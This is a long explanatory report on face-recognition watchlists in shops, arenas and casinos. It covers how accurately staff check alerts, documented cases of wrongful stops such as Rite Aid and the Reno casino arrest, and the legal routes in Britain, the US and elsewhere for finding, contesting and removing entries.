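Checking an alert at the door is harder in most respects than matching faces in a laboratory. The volunteers in the October 2026 study had sharp, evenly lit portraits, and most took up to ten minutes over 12 pairs. A guard has a small screen, a frame from a video and a visitor who is walking past. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) found that people became less accurate when they had less than four seconds per pair. Separately, their participants leaned towards answering "match" and got worse as the session went on, which suggests that guards may also get worse towards the end of a long shift.

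The phone may also show a label such as "Extreme Threat". The label describes the listed person's conduct, so it doesn't help a guard judge whether the visitor is that person. Nobody seems to have tested how such labels affect the way guards compare faces. A label could make a guard check more carefully, but it could also make the guard readier to accept the match, because letting a dangerous person in will probably get a guard into more trouble than wrongly questioning a stranger.

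The proportion of false alerts also affects how people check them. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave 78 people sets of face pairs in which half, a tenth or a twentieth of the pairs showed different people. When such pairs were rare, participants were more inclined to answer "match", although their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Supermarket staff may likewise become more inclined to accept an alert if most alerts are right.

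The guard does have the advantage of seeing the visitor in person. Height, build, a scar or a tattoo can rule out a match that the face alone suggests. Identification can too, but the guard has to confront the visitor to ask for it.

The Foodstuffs North Island trial is the best evidence that checking can work in a real shop. Staff left 534 alerts unconfirmed and approached the wrong person nine times. If all 534 were false, staff acted on fewer than 2 percent of the false alerts, a tenth of the laboratory rate. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* gives a lower count of five mistakes in about 875 approaches, or 1 in 175.

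The true rate is probably higher, because some of the 534 may have been correct and a wrong approach is counted only if somebody discovers the mistake. The stores also had two people checking, and pictures from their own cameras. Even so, a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss, and careful staff judging easier lookalikes may well do much better than untrained volunteers judging the hardest ones.

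Regulators found that Rite Aid didn't teach employees how to interpret alerts or warn them that alerts could be false. It also had no procedure for recording false alerts and what employees did about them. Without such records, the company couldn't tell how often its staff rejected alerts.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

A second reviewer helps, but less than multiplying the two reviewers' error rates would suggest. Howard and colleagues cite an experiment by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs of people matched faces more accurately than individuals, though the stronger partner's ability limited the gain. A rule that two employees must agree gives less protection if the second learns the first one's verdict before answering. In the label experiment, volunteers followed an answer just as readily when they believed it came from a person.

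Hiding the software's answer until reviewers have decided does not seem to make them more accurate. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people decide first and see the system's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Overall, they did about as well as when they saw it from the start. People who had correctly disagreed with the system kept their answer 84 percent of the time. But in about a quarter of the cases where the system was wrong, they had made the same mistake on their own, so nothing prompted them to look again. They ended up sharing 38 percent of the system's mistakes, compared with 28 percent when they saw its answer from the start.

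Hiding the similarity score from staff probably makes little difference to their accuracy. In an experiment with 75 people, Kokje and colleagues found that showing the score raised accuracy by about one percentage point overall and did not help when the system was wrong. The score may be even less useful at a door, where every alert has already passed the match threshold.

Some training works. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which untrained people improved after being told to compare particular facial features, but they add that the benefit depends on the method. White and colleagues report that giving people feedback on their answers has helped, while some recommended techniques have not. Only warning staff that the software makes mistakes may do little. When Kokje and colleagues told students that the same system was either 95 or 70 percent accurate, the students showed no clear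 difference in how well they caught its errors. An operator that says only that its staff are "trained" has therefore not shown that they can check an alert accurately.

Choosing staff who are already good at checking alerts may be cheaper than training everyone. The passport staff scored between 20 and 85 percent correct on a test that took about 40 minutes. An arena could give its guards a similar test and send alerts only to those who rarely accept a lookalike.

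White and colleagues also suggest adding known matches to the daily work to measure how often staff miss them. An arena could similarly test how often guards accept false matches by sending known lookalikes to their phones as practice alerts when no visitor is waiting. After 200 of these alerts, the arena would have a fair idea whether its guards accept closer to 5 or 30 percent of false matches.

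## Documented cases of people wrongly stopped or banned

At a store run by the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, software matched a Black customer to a watchlist photograph that employees later described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked the customer to leave before they realised that the alert was wrong. Rite Aid might have learned how its staff handled bad matches by sending them practice alerts.

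The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, described this incident when it sued Rite Aid in December 2023. Most accounts of mistaken stops consist of one customer's story and a company's reply, but the FTC also had Rite Aid's alert records. Its case is therefore the best evidence of how false matches affect customers in practice.

### Rite Aid's alerts from the wrong side of the country

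Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. It didn't tell customers and instructed employees not to tell them. According to the FTC (2023), the company trained store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and its watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people. It generally kept their pictures indefinitely.

Many of the pictures that Rite Aid employees enrolled in the face recognition system were poor. They included stills from security cameras, photos from employees' phones, and photographs of driving licences and video monitors. Rite Aid's rules called for even lighting, a neutral expression and both ears showing. But an employee told the software supplier that most pictures from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras worked worst.

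A single bad entry could set off alerts in stores across the chain. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx enrolled a picture that had set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99 percent of them in stores in or near Los Angeles. Another entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from coast to coast, and several times employees asked customers to leave because of it.

The Bronx entry produced nearly 5 percent of Rite Aid's alerts in that period, so the total must have been a little over 20,000. The 130 stores in the other example were more than half of those with the cameras. These figures imply roughly one alert per store per day, compared with one every three days in the Foodstuffs North Island trial.

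Part of the difference probably comes from Rite Aid sharing entries between distant stores, whereas each New Zealand supermarket searched only its own list. Between December 2019 and July 2020, Rite Aid's software produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that made the entry. A shoplifter from the Bronx is very unlikely to visit a pharmacy in Los Angeles, so searching for him there adds false alerts and almost no correct ones.

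The FTC could not calculate what share of alerts were false, because employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of them. They marked thousands of the rest as bad matches. The times and locations of alerts also point to errors, without relying on employees' judgment. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after another alert for the same entry in a distant place that one person could not plausibly have triggered both.

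### What Rite Aid's staff did with an alert

Each alert came with an instruction, which for most entries was "Approach and Identify". This meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to call out the listed person's name first, which might have exposed some mistakes, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. Employees recorded thousands of times they had asked someone to leave after a match to a nameless entry.

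For other entries, staff were only supposed to observe the customer or offer help. Employees who responded to these alerts more often recorded asking the customer to leave than observing them. An arena that marks some entries "watch only" should therefore not assume that its guards will follow that instruction.

Rite Aid's choice of stores also affected who faced these confrontations. About 80 percent of its pharmacies were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the pharmacies with face recognition were in other areas. Stores in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the cameras. This difference would have exposed people there to more mistakes even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone.

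The evidence that the software also made more mistakes in mainly Black or Asian areas is less direct. The FTC found that alerts in those areas, and alerts for entries with typically feminine names, were more likely to have low similarity scores. Low-scoring alerts were more often false, so higher error rates are likely, but the agency did not publish counts of false alerts for each group.

Employees acting on false alerts followed customers, searched them, and accused them in front of their children or employers. Some customers left without medicines they had come to buy. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, who was so upset that her mother missed work.

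Murphy's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* reports that Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations. The company said it had stopped using the technology before the investigation began, according to The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*. It settled without admitting or denying the claims, so they never went to trial. But the most damaging numbers came from records that the company and its supplier kept, and the Bronx entry is hard to explain innocently.

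A federal judge signed the settlement in February 2024. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years and gave it 45 days to delete the pictures and anything it had built from them. The FTC's summary mentions no payment to customers. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023), the FTC commissioner called the order a baseline for other companies and warned against reading it as support for face recognition in shops.

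The ban was still in force when Rite Aid closed its last 89 stores in the autumn of 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

### A driving licence that did not help

Jason Killinger, a UPS truck driver, was jailed because of a false match. On 17 September 2023, he stopped at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, at the end of a trip, and the casino's software matched him to a man the casino had barred months earlier for sleeping there. According to Killinger's lawyer, Keyser-Cooper (2026), in *Complaint*, the casino then called the police and said the software had positively identified the trespasser.

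Richard Jager, the officer who came, had good reasons to doubt the match. Killinger's identification did not fit the casino's record, and he and the barred man differed considerably in height and weight, according to CDLLife's *Trucker wrongly detained through casino’s AI identification software now suing officer*. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* reports that Jager conceded on body camera that Killinger might have a "doppelgänger running around", but also told him that the software reported a 100 percent match. CDLLife gives the figure as 99.9 percent. Both figures are similarity scores, not the chance that Killinger was the barred man.

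Jager arrested Killinger and wrote in his report that Killinger had "conflicting identification". Police held Killinger for 11 hours until his fingerprints showed who he was, according to Wide Open Country. Killinger claims in his lawsuit that he spent four of those hours in handcuffs, and that they bruised him and hurt his shoulder.

A licence with a different name should expose a false match, as it would for Clare Denham at the invented arena. Jager treated the different name as a sign of deception. The barred man might have returned with a forged licence, but a valid-looking licence in another name should still lower the chance that the alert is right. If one barred person in 20 carries a convincing forgery and innocent visitors carry real licences, that chance would fall from 90 percent to 31 percent, or from the arena's 17 percent to 1 percent.

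The casino settled with Killinger, who then sued Jager. A Reno detective testified that she had concluded the jailing was wrong and that she was under orders not to write a report about it, according to a This Is Reno story listed by the AI Incident Database. If so, the police department's files would have omitted some of the evidence of the mistake that its own staff had found.

The dispute has since grown to include the city. Killinger's side alleges that poor training has led Reno police to make thousands of unlawful arrests based on face recognition matches, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. An arrest can be unlawful for lack of evidence even when police have the right person, so the number, if accurate, doesn't mean that thousands of people were misidentified.

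*Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, are supporting Killinger. By mid-October 2026, the police department's liability had come to depend on how it trained its officers, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026). The match in Reno came from a private company's list of unwanted guests, but searches that detectives run themselves have also led to wrongful arrests.

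### A skating rink and a football stadium

In July 2021, Lamya Robinson, a Black 14-year-old, went to meet friends at Riverside Arena, a roller-skating rink in Livonia, Michigan. Staff scanned her face and refused to let her in, saying she had taken part in a brawl there that March. Robinson told a local television station that she had never been to the rink, according to Michigan Public's *Young Black girl says facial recognition software mistake barred her* (2021).

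According to Deadline Detroit, the managers said Robinson's face was a 97 percent match to that of a girl they had previously identified as a troublemaker. Bedoya later wrote that a computer had told security "with 97% confidence" that Robinson had been in a fight. This wording combines two claims, because the software compared two faces, while the information about the fight came from whoever had made the entry.

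Robinson's mother saw the refusal as racial profiling, objecting in Fox 5 NY's *Black teen kicked out of skating rink* that "every young Black, brown girl with glasses fits the profile". Many face recognition programs produce more false matches for Black people, women and children than for white men, so a mistake is quite plausible. But the claim of a mistake rests on the family's account, which contradicts the program's match score. The parents were considering legal action at the time, and no court seems to have examined the pictures.

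Brazilian news outlets reported that police in Aracaju took João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old football supporter, out of the stands during a match in April 2024 because a face recognition system had wrongly matched him to a wanted man. The officers searched him, checked his documents and let him go. The state government then suspended its police force's use of the system.

The stadium system was used to find people the police wanted to arrest, not banned supporters, which makes a false match more serious. A guard can turn away someone he thinks is a banned fan, but an officer who thinks he has found a fugitive has to assume that the man may run or fight.

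### The wrong customer at Sainsbury's

Employees ordered Warren Rajah out of the Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, and took his shopping from him in front of other customers, and nobody explained why, according to SmarterArticles. Rajah, who is 42 and works in sales, told The Independent that after being forced out of a place "you automatically think you've done something wrong".

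Facewatch said that it "did not play any part" in staff approaching him, according to Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition*. That seems to conflict with Sainsbury's later explanation that the system had sent an alert about somebody else and staff had then approached the wrong man. If Sainsbury's is right, the software worked, but staff would have had no reason to look for anyone without its alert.

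Facewatch also told Rajah that its database held no incidents or alerts associated with him. This rules out an entry in his name, but the software could still have mistaken his face for a listed man's, because the alert would then presumably have been filed under the listed man. The camera picture attached to the alert would show whether the software or the employees picked out Rajah, but neither company seems to have published it.

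Matt Arnold, 46, was waiting at a self-service checkout in a Sainsbury's in Dulwich in August 2026 when staff told him they couldn't serve him because of an alleged incident earlier that week, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*. Sainsbury's apologised, and Facewatch said its facial recognition technology was "not at fault", but neither seems to have explained how staff connected Arnold with the incident.

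Sainsbury's kept using Facewatch after the Arnold case, though the headlines about him also left this unclear. It suspended the system only at the branch where staff had challenged him, according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*. The BBC also reported a pause in one shop, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026). *Sainsbury’s sticks with facial recognition despite “false shoplifter” controversy* (Neerman, 2026) reported on 19 August that the chain was continuing to expand the system.

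Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch said that such mistakes are "inevitable" when a retailer checks hundreds of thousands of people. Some mistakes are almost certain with that many checks, but their number depends on the software's settings and on what staff do after an alert, both of which Sainsbury's could change.

### Accusations about an earlier visit

Byron Long, the customer who had bought cat treats, at least learned what he was accused of. Staff at B&M's Cardiff shop said he had stolen during a visit three weeks earlier, but the shop's own recording of that visit cleared him.

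B&M apologised and offered Long a £25 voucher, a third of the value of the goods it had accused him of stealing. He refused it, and Big Brother Watch complained to the data protection regulator on his behalf. Someone searching the recordings for a thief may have picked out the wrong customer, or identified the customer correctly but linked him to the wrong theft. Either way, the footage that cleared him existed before anyone accused him, and a proper check at the time would have found it.

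SmarterArticles also reports that staff in a Home Bargains shop wrongly challenged Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old retired health and safety professional from Chester, one lunchtime in February 2026.

In other cases the operator listed the person it meant to, but its reasons were questionable. The man who looked like Killinger had been listed only for falling asleep in a casino. MSG banned a graphic designer who had once made a T-shirt mocking its owner. Rite Aid's list included children. Such an entry can be unfair without any mistaken identity, so the operator may see nothing to correct.

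### The burden of proving it

A wrongly accused customer often has to prove that something did not happen. Robinson could say that she had never been to the rink, but few people can prove that they have never been somewhere. Long was lucky that the shop still had the recording from three weeks earlier. If B&M had deleted it, he would have needed a receipt for a packet of cat treats, and even that would not have shown that he took nothing else.

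People trying to clear their names can also have to give the company more personal information. Rajah had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph of his face to learn that he was not in its database. A company can't search for a face without a picture of it, and it should not tell a stranger whether someone else is on the list. But the burden falls on a man who had done nothing wrong. Sainsbury's later offered him a £75 voucher.

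The effects can outlast the stop. The FTC quotes a complaint in which a customer told Rite Aid that walking into a store no longer felt the same and that not every Black man is a thief. Bedoya points out that shop staff followed Black customers around long before face recognition. He thinks the technology makes this worse because people tend to trust computers, and an employee who might have doubted his own hunch has an alert to support it.

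The inconvenience also depends on the kind of business. Someone wrongly barred from a skating rink can probably skate elsewhere, but someone barred from the only nearby pharmacy may have to travel for medicine. If several local shops share the entry, buying groceries becomes difficult too.

### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

Twenty-one people have told the campaign group Big Brother Watch that shops wrongly flagged them. This count includes only people who knew about the group and contacted it, so dividing it by Facewatch's 500,000 alerts a year, which gives one mistake in every 24,000 alerts, would probably understate the error rate.

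The 21 complaints in a year could reflect very different numbers of mistakes. If Facewatch's 99.98 percent accuracy refers to alerts, about 100 of its alerts are wrong each year, and about one in five of the people affected complained. If British staff approach the wrong person as often as staff did in the New Zealand trial, once in every 194 alerts, there are about 2,600 wrong approaches a year, and fewer than one in 100 of the people affected complained. The lower share is more believable, because most people who are embarrassed in a supermarket probably don't write to a campaign group about it.

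Some of the 21 may also have been on the list for good reason. Shoplifters can complain too, and a campaign group usually can't see the alert or the shop's recordings. Removing these cases would lower the count, but probably by much less than adding the missing complaints would raise it.

Journalists prefer cases they can verify, and that affects which mistakes become public. Killinger had his fingerprints as evidence, and Long had the shop's recording. But a regular supermarket customer might be told that she stole a bottle of gin on a Tuesday in March. If she can't remember the day and the recording is gone, a reporter has only her word for it. Errors in the list itself are therefore probably more common, relative to mistaken identity, than the published cases suggest.

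The number of known cases in a country also depends on who looks for them, so one country may have more published cases than another only because more people there were looking. In Britain, a campaign group collects complaints and newspapers follow them up, while in New Zealand the privacy regulator studied a trial in which stores counted their mistakes.

The Rite Aid case best shows why counting news stories is a poor way to measure how often people are misidentified. Employees marked thousands of alerts as false in eight months, but the company kept the system secret from customers until Reuters revealed it in July 2020. Before then, a customer whom staff had asked to leave could have blamed a rude manager, her clothes or her skin colour, but she had no reason to suspect that the system had matched her to a photograph of someone else on the other side of the country.

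## How listed people find out, object and get removed, and what the law requires

Rite Aid's customers couldn't contest the company's watchlist because they didn't know it existed. People on most lists still find out only when a guard stops them. The guard usually can't say who made the entry, and the customer may never have heard of the company that has that information.

### Finding out who holds the record

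Staff at a Budgens shop accused a woman of stealing "loads of meat" the week before and told her to leave, according to TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*. She hadn't been there for months. To clear her name, she needs the footage of the theft and the picture that staff compared with her face. Facewatch, which supplies Budgens, would normally have the picture, while the shop would have any footage it didn't upload. The shop makes the accusation and Facewatch approves it, so each company can truthfully say that the other made one of the decisions behind a mistake.

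After Home Bargains staff in Chester wrongly challenged Ian Clayton, Facewatch said it had permanently deleted his image and "the associated record". This means he had been on the list, and staff had not simply mistaken him for someone else. Facewatch also said Home Bargains had completed a full review, according to longform.social, which seems to have reposted a GB News report. Home Bargains reportedly offered Clayton £100 to keep the details confidential, and he refused.

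Warren Rajah had the opposite problem. Facewatch told him he wasn't on its list, but only Sainsbury's could explain why its employees had picked him out.

British data protection law requires the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data, to answer such questions. If a shop and its supplier decide together, the customer can send her request to either. Facewatch chooses which alerts each shop receives, so it can hardly claim that it only stores the shop's data.

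### Asking for the record

*Biometrics* (2026), a guide from CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, tells shoppers to write down the date, the store and what staff said. It then advises them to ask the shop how to challenge the decision and to request their data under Article 15 of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law. The next step is to complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

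Companies normally have a month to answer a request. If Clare Denham writes to the supplier only after the shop tells her that the supplier has the entry, two months may pass before she sees anything. Many shops also overwrite their footage after about a month, so she should write to both companies on the first day and ask the shop to keep the recordings of her visit and of the alleged theft.

The supplier will probably ask Clare for a photograph, but a search with it can miss her entry. If the entry came from a blurred camera still, her sharp passport photograph may score below the match threshold, and the supplier will tell her in good faith that she isn't listed. Giving the time and place of the confrontation is safer, because staff can then look up the alert. A copy of her passport proves little if the entry has no name, although it would help with a list that includes names, such as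 MSG's list of lawyers.

A company may withhold details if disclosing them would hinder the prevention of crime, and it can usually hide a witness's name. If it reveals only "theft, 3 March", Clare will struggle to show that she paid. She can also demand that the company stop using the entry while it checks the facts she disputes, though exceptions for crime prevention may limit this right. Pausing the entry could matter more to her than getting a copy of the data, because guards might otherwise stop her every week until the company replies.

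Americans have fewer rights of this kind. California lets people ask businesses to disclose, correct or delete their data, but the law mainly covers companies with revenue above about $25 million or data on at least 100,000 consumers, so it may not cover a single bar. New York has no equivalent law, so a New Yorker on an arena's list may have to sue to see the entry.

### Removing every copy

If Clare wins, the shop must delete the entry from its own system, and the supplier must delete it from the shared list. Other shops may have saved her picture, and the police may have received it through Facewatch Live. If five organisations had a copy and each had a 95 percent chance of deleting it, there would be a 23 percent chance that at least one copy survived.

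Under British law, a controller that corrects or deletes data must tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Clare can ask who received it. Erie County, in western New York, has adopted a stricter check on deletion. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the county's law requires businesses in some circumstances to certify by affidavit that they have permanently destroyed customers' biometric data (measurements of the face or body that can identify a person).

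Deleting the entry also removes the evidence that it was wrong, so a guard who remembers only that Clare "was on the list" may add her again. The company could keep a short note of the rejected accusation, with its date and the shop's name but no face template, and check new reports against it.

### When a venue may refuse a ticket holder

Aqueduct racetrack barred a man named Coley Madden, apparently because it mistook him for Owney Madden, a reputed bookmaker for the gangster Frank Costello. In 1947 New York's highest court held that the track could exclude anyone without giving a reason, unless it did so because of race, creed, colour or national origin, so a mistaken identity did not make the ban unlawful.

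Many American businesses still have this freedom, though states differ. New Jersey's supreme court ruled in 1982 that a casino could not bar Ken Uston for counting cards, because only the state's gaming regulator could make such a rule. British shops may also turn most people away, but not because of their race, religion or philosophical belief. An operator that lists the members of a religious group could therefore break the law even if every name is correct.

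Section 40-b of New York's Civil Rights Law bars theatres, music halls, concert halls and circuses from refusing anyone over 21 who arrives in reasonable time with a ticket, as Ruff (2025) explains in *Privacy vs. Security*. Venues may still keep out disruptive people. Larry Hutcher, the ticket resellers' lawyer, relied on this section when he and others sued MSG over its ban.

In March 2023, the Appellate Division, First Department ruled in *Hutcher v Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp* (2023) that MSG must admit the lawyers to concerts and theatrical performances if they arrive with valid tickets after the doors open. The judges also held that the section doesn't cover sport, so the ruling didn't help Hutcher, a Knicks season-ticket holder, get into basketball games.

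The court's reading of section 40-b produces odd results for other banned lawyers. MSG removed Alexis Majano from a Knicks game in November 2022 and kept Nicolette Landi out of a Mariah Carey concert the next month, according to Free Speech Project's *Madison Square Garden’s use of facial recognition technology to bar certain lawyers* (2023). Under that reading, the law protected Landi at the concert but not Majano at the game, although MSG had banned both because of their law firms.

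The ruling also threw out an injunction that had forced MSG to let ticket holders in. The judges reasoned that the lawyers could not get a court order because the legislature had already provided a monetary remedy, a penalty of $100 to $500 per violation. A large company can pay that and keep turning ticket holders away.

In June 2023 a trial judge awarded one plaintiff, Myron Rabji, $662.35. The Appellate Division, First Department reversed the award that December as premature, because MSG hadn't yet filed its answer to the revised complaint. It let the section 40-b claims stand, but the plaintiffs had already said they would not pursue the case, which ended without a final judgment on the ban. Ruff writes that the court granted MSG's motions to dismiss, which is wrong for the section 40-b claims.

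Two state agencies also looked at the ban. Attorney General Letitia James warned MSG in January 2023 that the ban might violate anti-discrimination laws and discourage lawyers from taking sexual harassment or job discrimination cases, CBS News reported. In her letter, she asked questions but did not find a violation, and there seems to have been no public outcome.

The State Liquor Authority charged MSG with breaking a rule that licensed venues must be open to the public. It dropped those charges in a July 2026 settlement, and MSG's three New York venues paid $10,000 each for an unauthorised corporate change (Kost, 2026, *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork*). The authority said that the settlement didn't endorse the exclusions and that it was reviewing whether its rules should cover access.

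The New York State Bar Association (2023) recommended in its final report that legislators extend section 40-b to sport. A bill to do so has been in an Assembly committee since January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A06310* (2025). The bill would remove the main legal reason for treating Majano and Landi differently, but it would not stop venues from scanning faces.

New York's city council is considering a much broader ban. The bill would forbid arenas, shops and other businesses open to the public from using biometric recognition on customers, and would let customers sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation. Lane (2026) reported in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* that 28 of the council's 51 members were co-sponsors by August, but the speaker, Julie Menin, had not endorsed it. On 13 November, the campaign group S.T.O.P.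 was still urging the council to pass a ban.

State legislators have been more willing to require signs. In May 2026, the Senate voted 55 to 5 to make shops that collect customers' biometric data post warnings at every entrance, according to Recording Law's *New York Biometric Bill (S2539) Clears Senate, Heads to Assembly* (2026). The Assembly's version was still awaiting a vote in June, according to Legilist's *A 1558* (2025). IQ Magazine's *Fresh efforts behind New York biometric ban for venues* reports that sponsors have revived a separate state bill to ban biometrics at venues.

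### Scanning everyone to find a few

New York City requires businesses to tell customers about biometric collection, and since 2021 has forbidden them to sell the data or "otherwise profit from the transaction" of it, as quoted in Constangy's *Fan challenges use of facial recognition at New York Mets’ Citi Field*. Two visitors sued Madison Square Garden, arguing that it profited because its bans discouraged costly lawsuits. Federal judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed their case in May 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Madison Square Garden Beats Suit Over Facial ID System at Venues* (2024). He reasoned that deterring lawsuits was not a direct profit from the data, ID Tech Wire reported. An arena in the city can therefore scan everyone at the door if it puts up a sign and doesn't trade the data.

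Since 2008, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has required a business to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face. Customers can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and the state's supreme court has held that they needn't prove any harm beyond the violation itself. Ruff points out that MSG therefore can't scan visitors to its Chicago Theatre as it does at Radio City. The law doesn't ban face watchlists, but few shops could collect a signature from everyone who walks in, and the people on the list would presumably refuse.

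British law allows companies to scan people without consent if they can justify it. Preventing crime is a legitimate interest, but a company must weigh it against the rights of everyone it scans and meet extra conditions for biometric data. In its March 2023 letter to Facewatch, the ICO accepted this interest and said there were legal ways to pursue it, but found that the company had failed to balance it against people's rights. Bonner wrote that the decision to close the case was "not a blanket approval" of Facewatch or of live face recognition, and that each new use must be judged on its own merits.

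One of the provisions the ICO cited covers preventing and detecting unlawful acts. A supermarket can plausibly rely on it to look for a shoplifter, but an arena that scans every visitor to find its critics almost certainly could not, because criticising an arena is legal.

Since then, the ICO has done less to check shops than this reasoning might suggest. The face recognition audits in the ICO (2026) strategy update are all of police forces. The ICO's guidance, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, gives the example of a concert where an employee examines each suggested match before anyone stops a visitor. Stricter rules apply if the software decides alone. To avoid them, staff must have a real influence on the outcome, and guards who accept nearly every alert arguably don't.

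Spain's data protection agency was stricter in 2021, when it fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.52 million for using face recognition in dozens of stores to find people whom courts had banned from its premises. The agency held that the system was disproportionate, and that a court order against one offender didn't justify processing the faces of everyone else who came in, including children and employees. Because judges had approved the bans, Mercadona's list had better evidence behind it than almost any other in this field, but the list's accuracy did not make the scanning lawful.

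In 2019 Denmark's regulator gave the football club Brøndby permission to scan fans for people on its ban list. Big Brother Watch therefore goes too far in *Innocent shoppers are being WRONGLY blacklisted by shops using facial recognition* when it argues that live face recognition by private companies is banned in the rest of Europe.

Australia's privacy regulator found in 2024 that the hardware chain Bunnings had broken the law by collecting customers' sensitive information without consent, Biometric Update reported. Bunnings had scanned the face of every person who entered any of more than 60 stores. It deleted unmatched faces within a fraction of a second, but the regulator held that this still counted as collection.

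In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the finding on consent. It held that Bunnings was entitled to use the system without consent for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting people from violence. But it upheld findings that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the system.

The regulator had ruled in September 2025 against the discount chain Kmart, which had scanned everyone entering 28 stores, mainly to catch people claiming fraudulent refunds. The regulator held that Kmart couldn't rely on the exception for tackling unlawful activity, because the system did little to prevent fraud and affected thousands of people nobody suspected. The Bunnings ruling may help other shops that face violence justify scanning customers, but refund fraud seems a weaker justification.

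### Whether the list has to be accurate

The UK GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. The ICO told Facewatch it had breached eight provisions. The accuracy rule was not among them, but the ICO had apparently not tested a sample of entries.

The duty to keep accurate records may not cover an entry that reports a mistaken suspicion. Suppose an entry says that a manager suspected Clare of stealing gin. If the manager did suspect her, the entry may be accurate even though she paid for it, whereas an entry that calls her a thief is false. A company can reduce its legal risk by recording suspicions as suspicions, but a guard who sees Clare's face beside the word "theft" is unlikely to notice the distinction.

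Lavinia McIntyre, a former police officer, had to leave a Budgens shop after staff wrongly identified her as a shoplifter. In Big Brother Watch's *Ex-police officer wrongly flagged as a shoplifter in shop using facial recognition* (2026), the group's legal officer, Jasleen Chaggar, objects that people face criminal accusations "without any standard of proof or appeals". Facewatch does set a standard of reasonable suspicion, but the accused person has no hearing to contest the accusation.

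Defamation law offers another remedy. A guard who calls an honest customer a thief in front of others has made a false and damaging statement, and so has a shop that sends the accusation to its neighbours. But English law requires serious harm to reputation, and courts in England and the United States often protect honest warnings between businesses with a shared interest. The customer may then have to prove malice, or in some places recklessness. She usually has only a year to sue, and may not discover the entry in that time. The gamblers who won their case against Griffin Investigations could at least show that casinos had detained them.

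The US law on credit reports would be more useful to listed people if it covered exclusion lists. It requires reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy". That duty was at issue in the case of Sergio Ramirez, whom TransUnion matched by name alone. Agencies must generally investigate a dispute within 30 days, and a business that refuses someone because of a report must tell them so and name the agency.

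It is unsettled whether this law covers shared ban lists, and no court seems to have decided the point for a list used at the door. Patronscan and similar companies collect information about people's conduct and supply it to other businesses for money, much as a reporting agency does. But the law covers only reports that someone uses, or expects to use, for purposes such as credit, insurance or employment. It also recognises a "legitimate business need" in a transaction that the consumer starts. A banned customer could argue that ordering a drink is such a transaction, while the supplier would reply that Congress meant loans and leases.

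Whether US credit reporting law covers an accusation can depend on how the record is used. American retailers once pooled records of employees suspected of theft in a database called Esteem, and in 2012 a federal court let people sue under that law because employers used the database to screen applicants. An arena's own list is harder to bring under the law, which generally excludes a company's first-hand records of its dealings with a person.

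### An accuracy duty that outsiders could test

Members of the Biometrics Institute, an international industry association, have agreed that they need to deal with questions about how companies govern watchlists, Biometric Update reports. A legal duty to keep an "accurate list" would be hard to enforce unless an inspector could check it. Existing rules already contain most of the parts:

| Requirement | What an inspector would check | Who already has a similar duty |
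|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each entry | Footage or a statement showing how the person met the list's rule | California police using the state's gang database |
| Expiry date | Whether the entry and its copies disappear on time | Illinois businesses, which must destroy face data when its purpose ends or within three years of the last contact |
| Log of false alerts by group | Each alert, what staff did and whether it was right | Rite Aid, whose order required testing for unequal errors if it used such a system again |
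| Notice with reasons | Whether the person learned what happened, when and who made the entry | American lenders and employers, in part, when they act on a credit report |
| Independent appeal | Whether someone outside the company can order removal | Nevada, for its official list of people barred from casinos |

None of these duties fits private lists exactly, and Rite Aid has closed all its stores. But an exclusion list can include a hearing, as Nevada's does. The state notifies the person it proposes to bar, who can contest the listing before the gaming regulator and then go to court. California lets people whom police have put in the gang database challenge the entry and ask a judge to review it. A casino doesn't have to offer either step for its private list, although that list may keep the same gambler out of just as many gambling rooms.

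Independent reviewers could estimate how often each racial group sets off a false alert by classifying only the stored alert pictures and using a sample count of visitors. The log doesn't need to record every visitor's apparent race.

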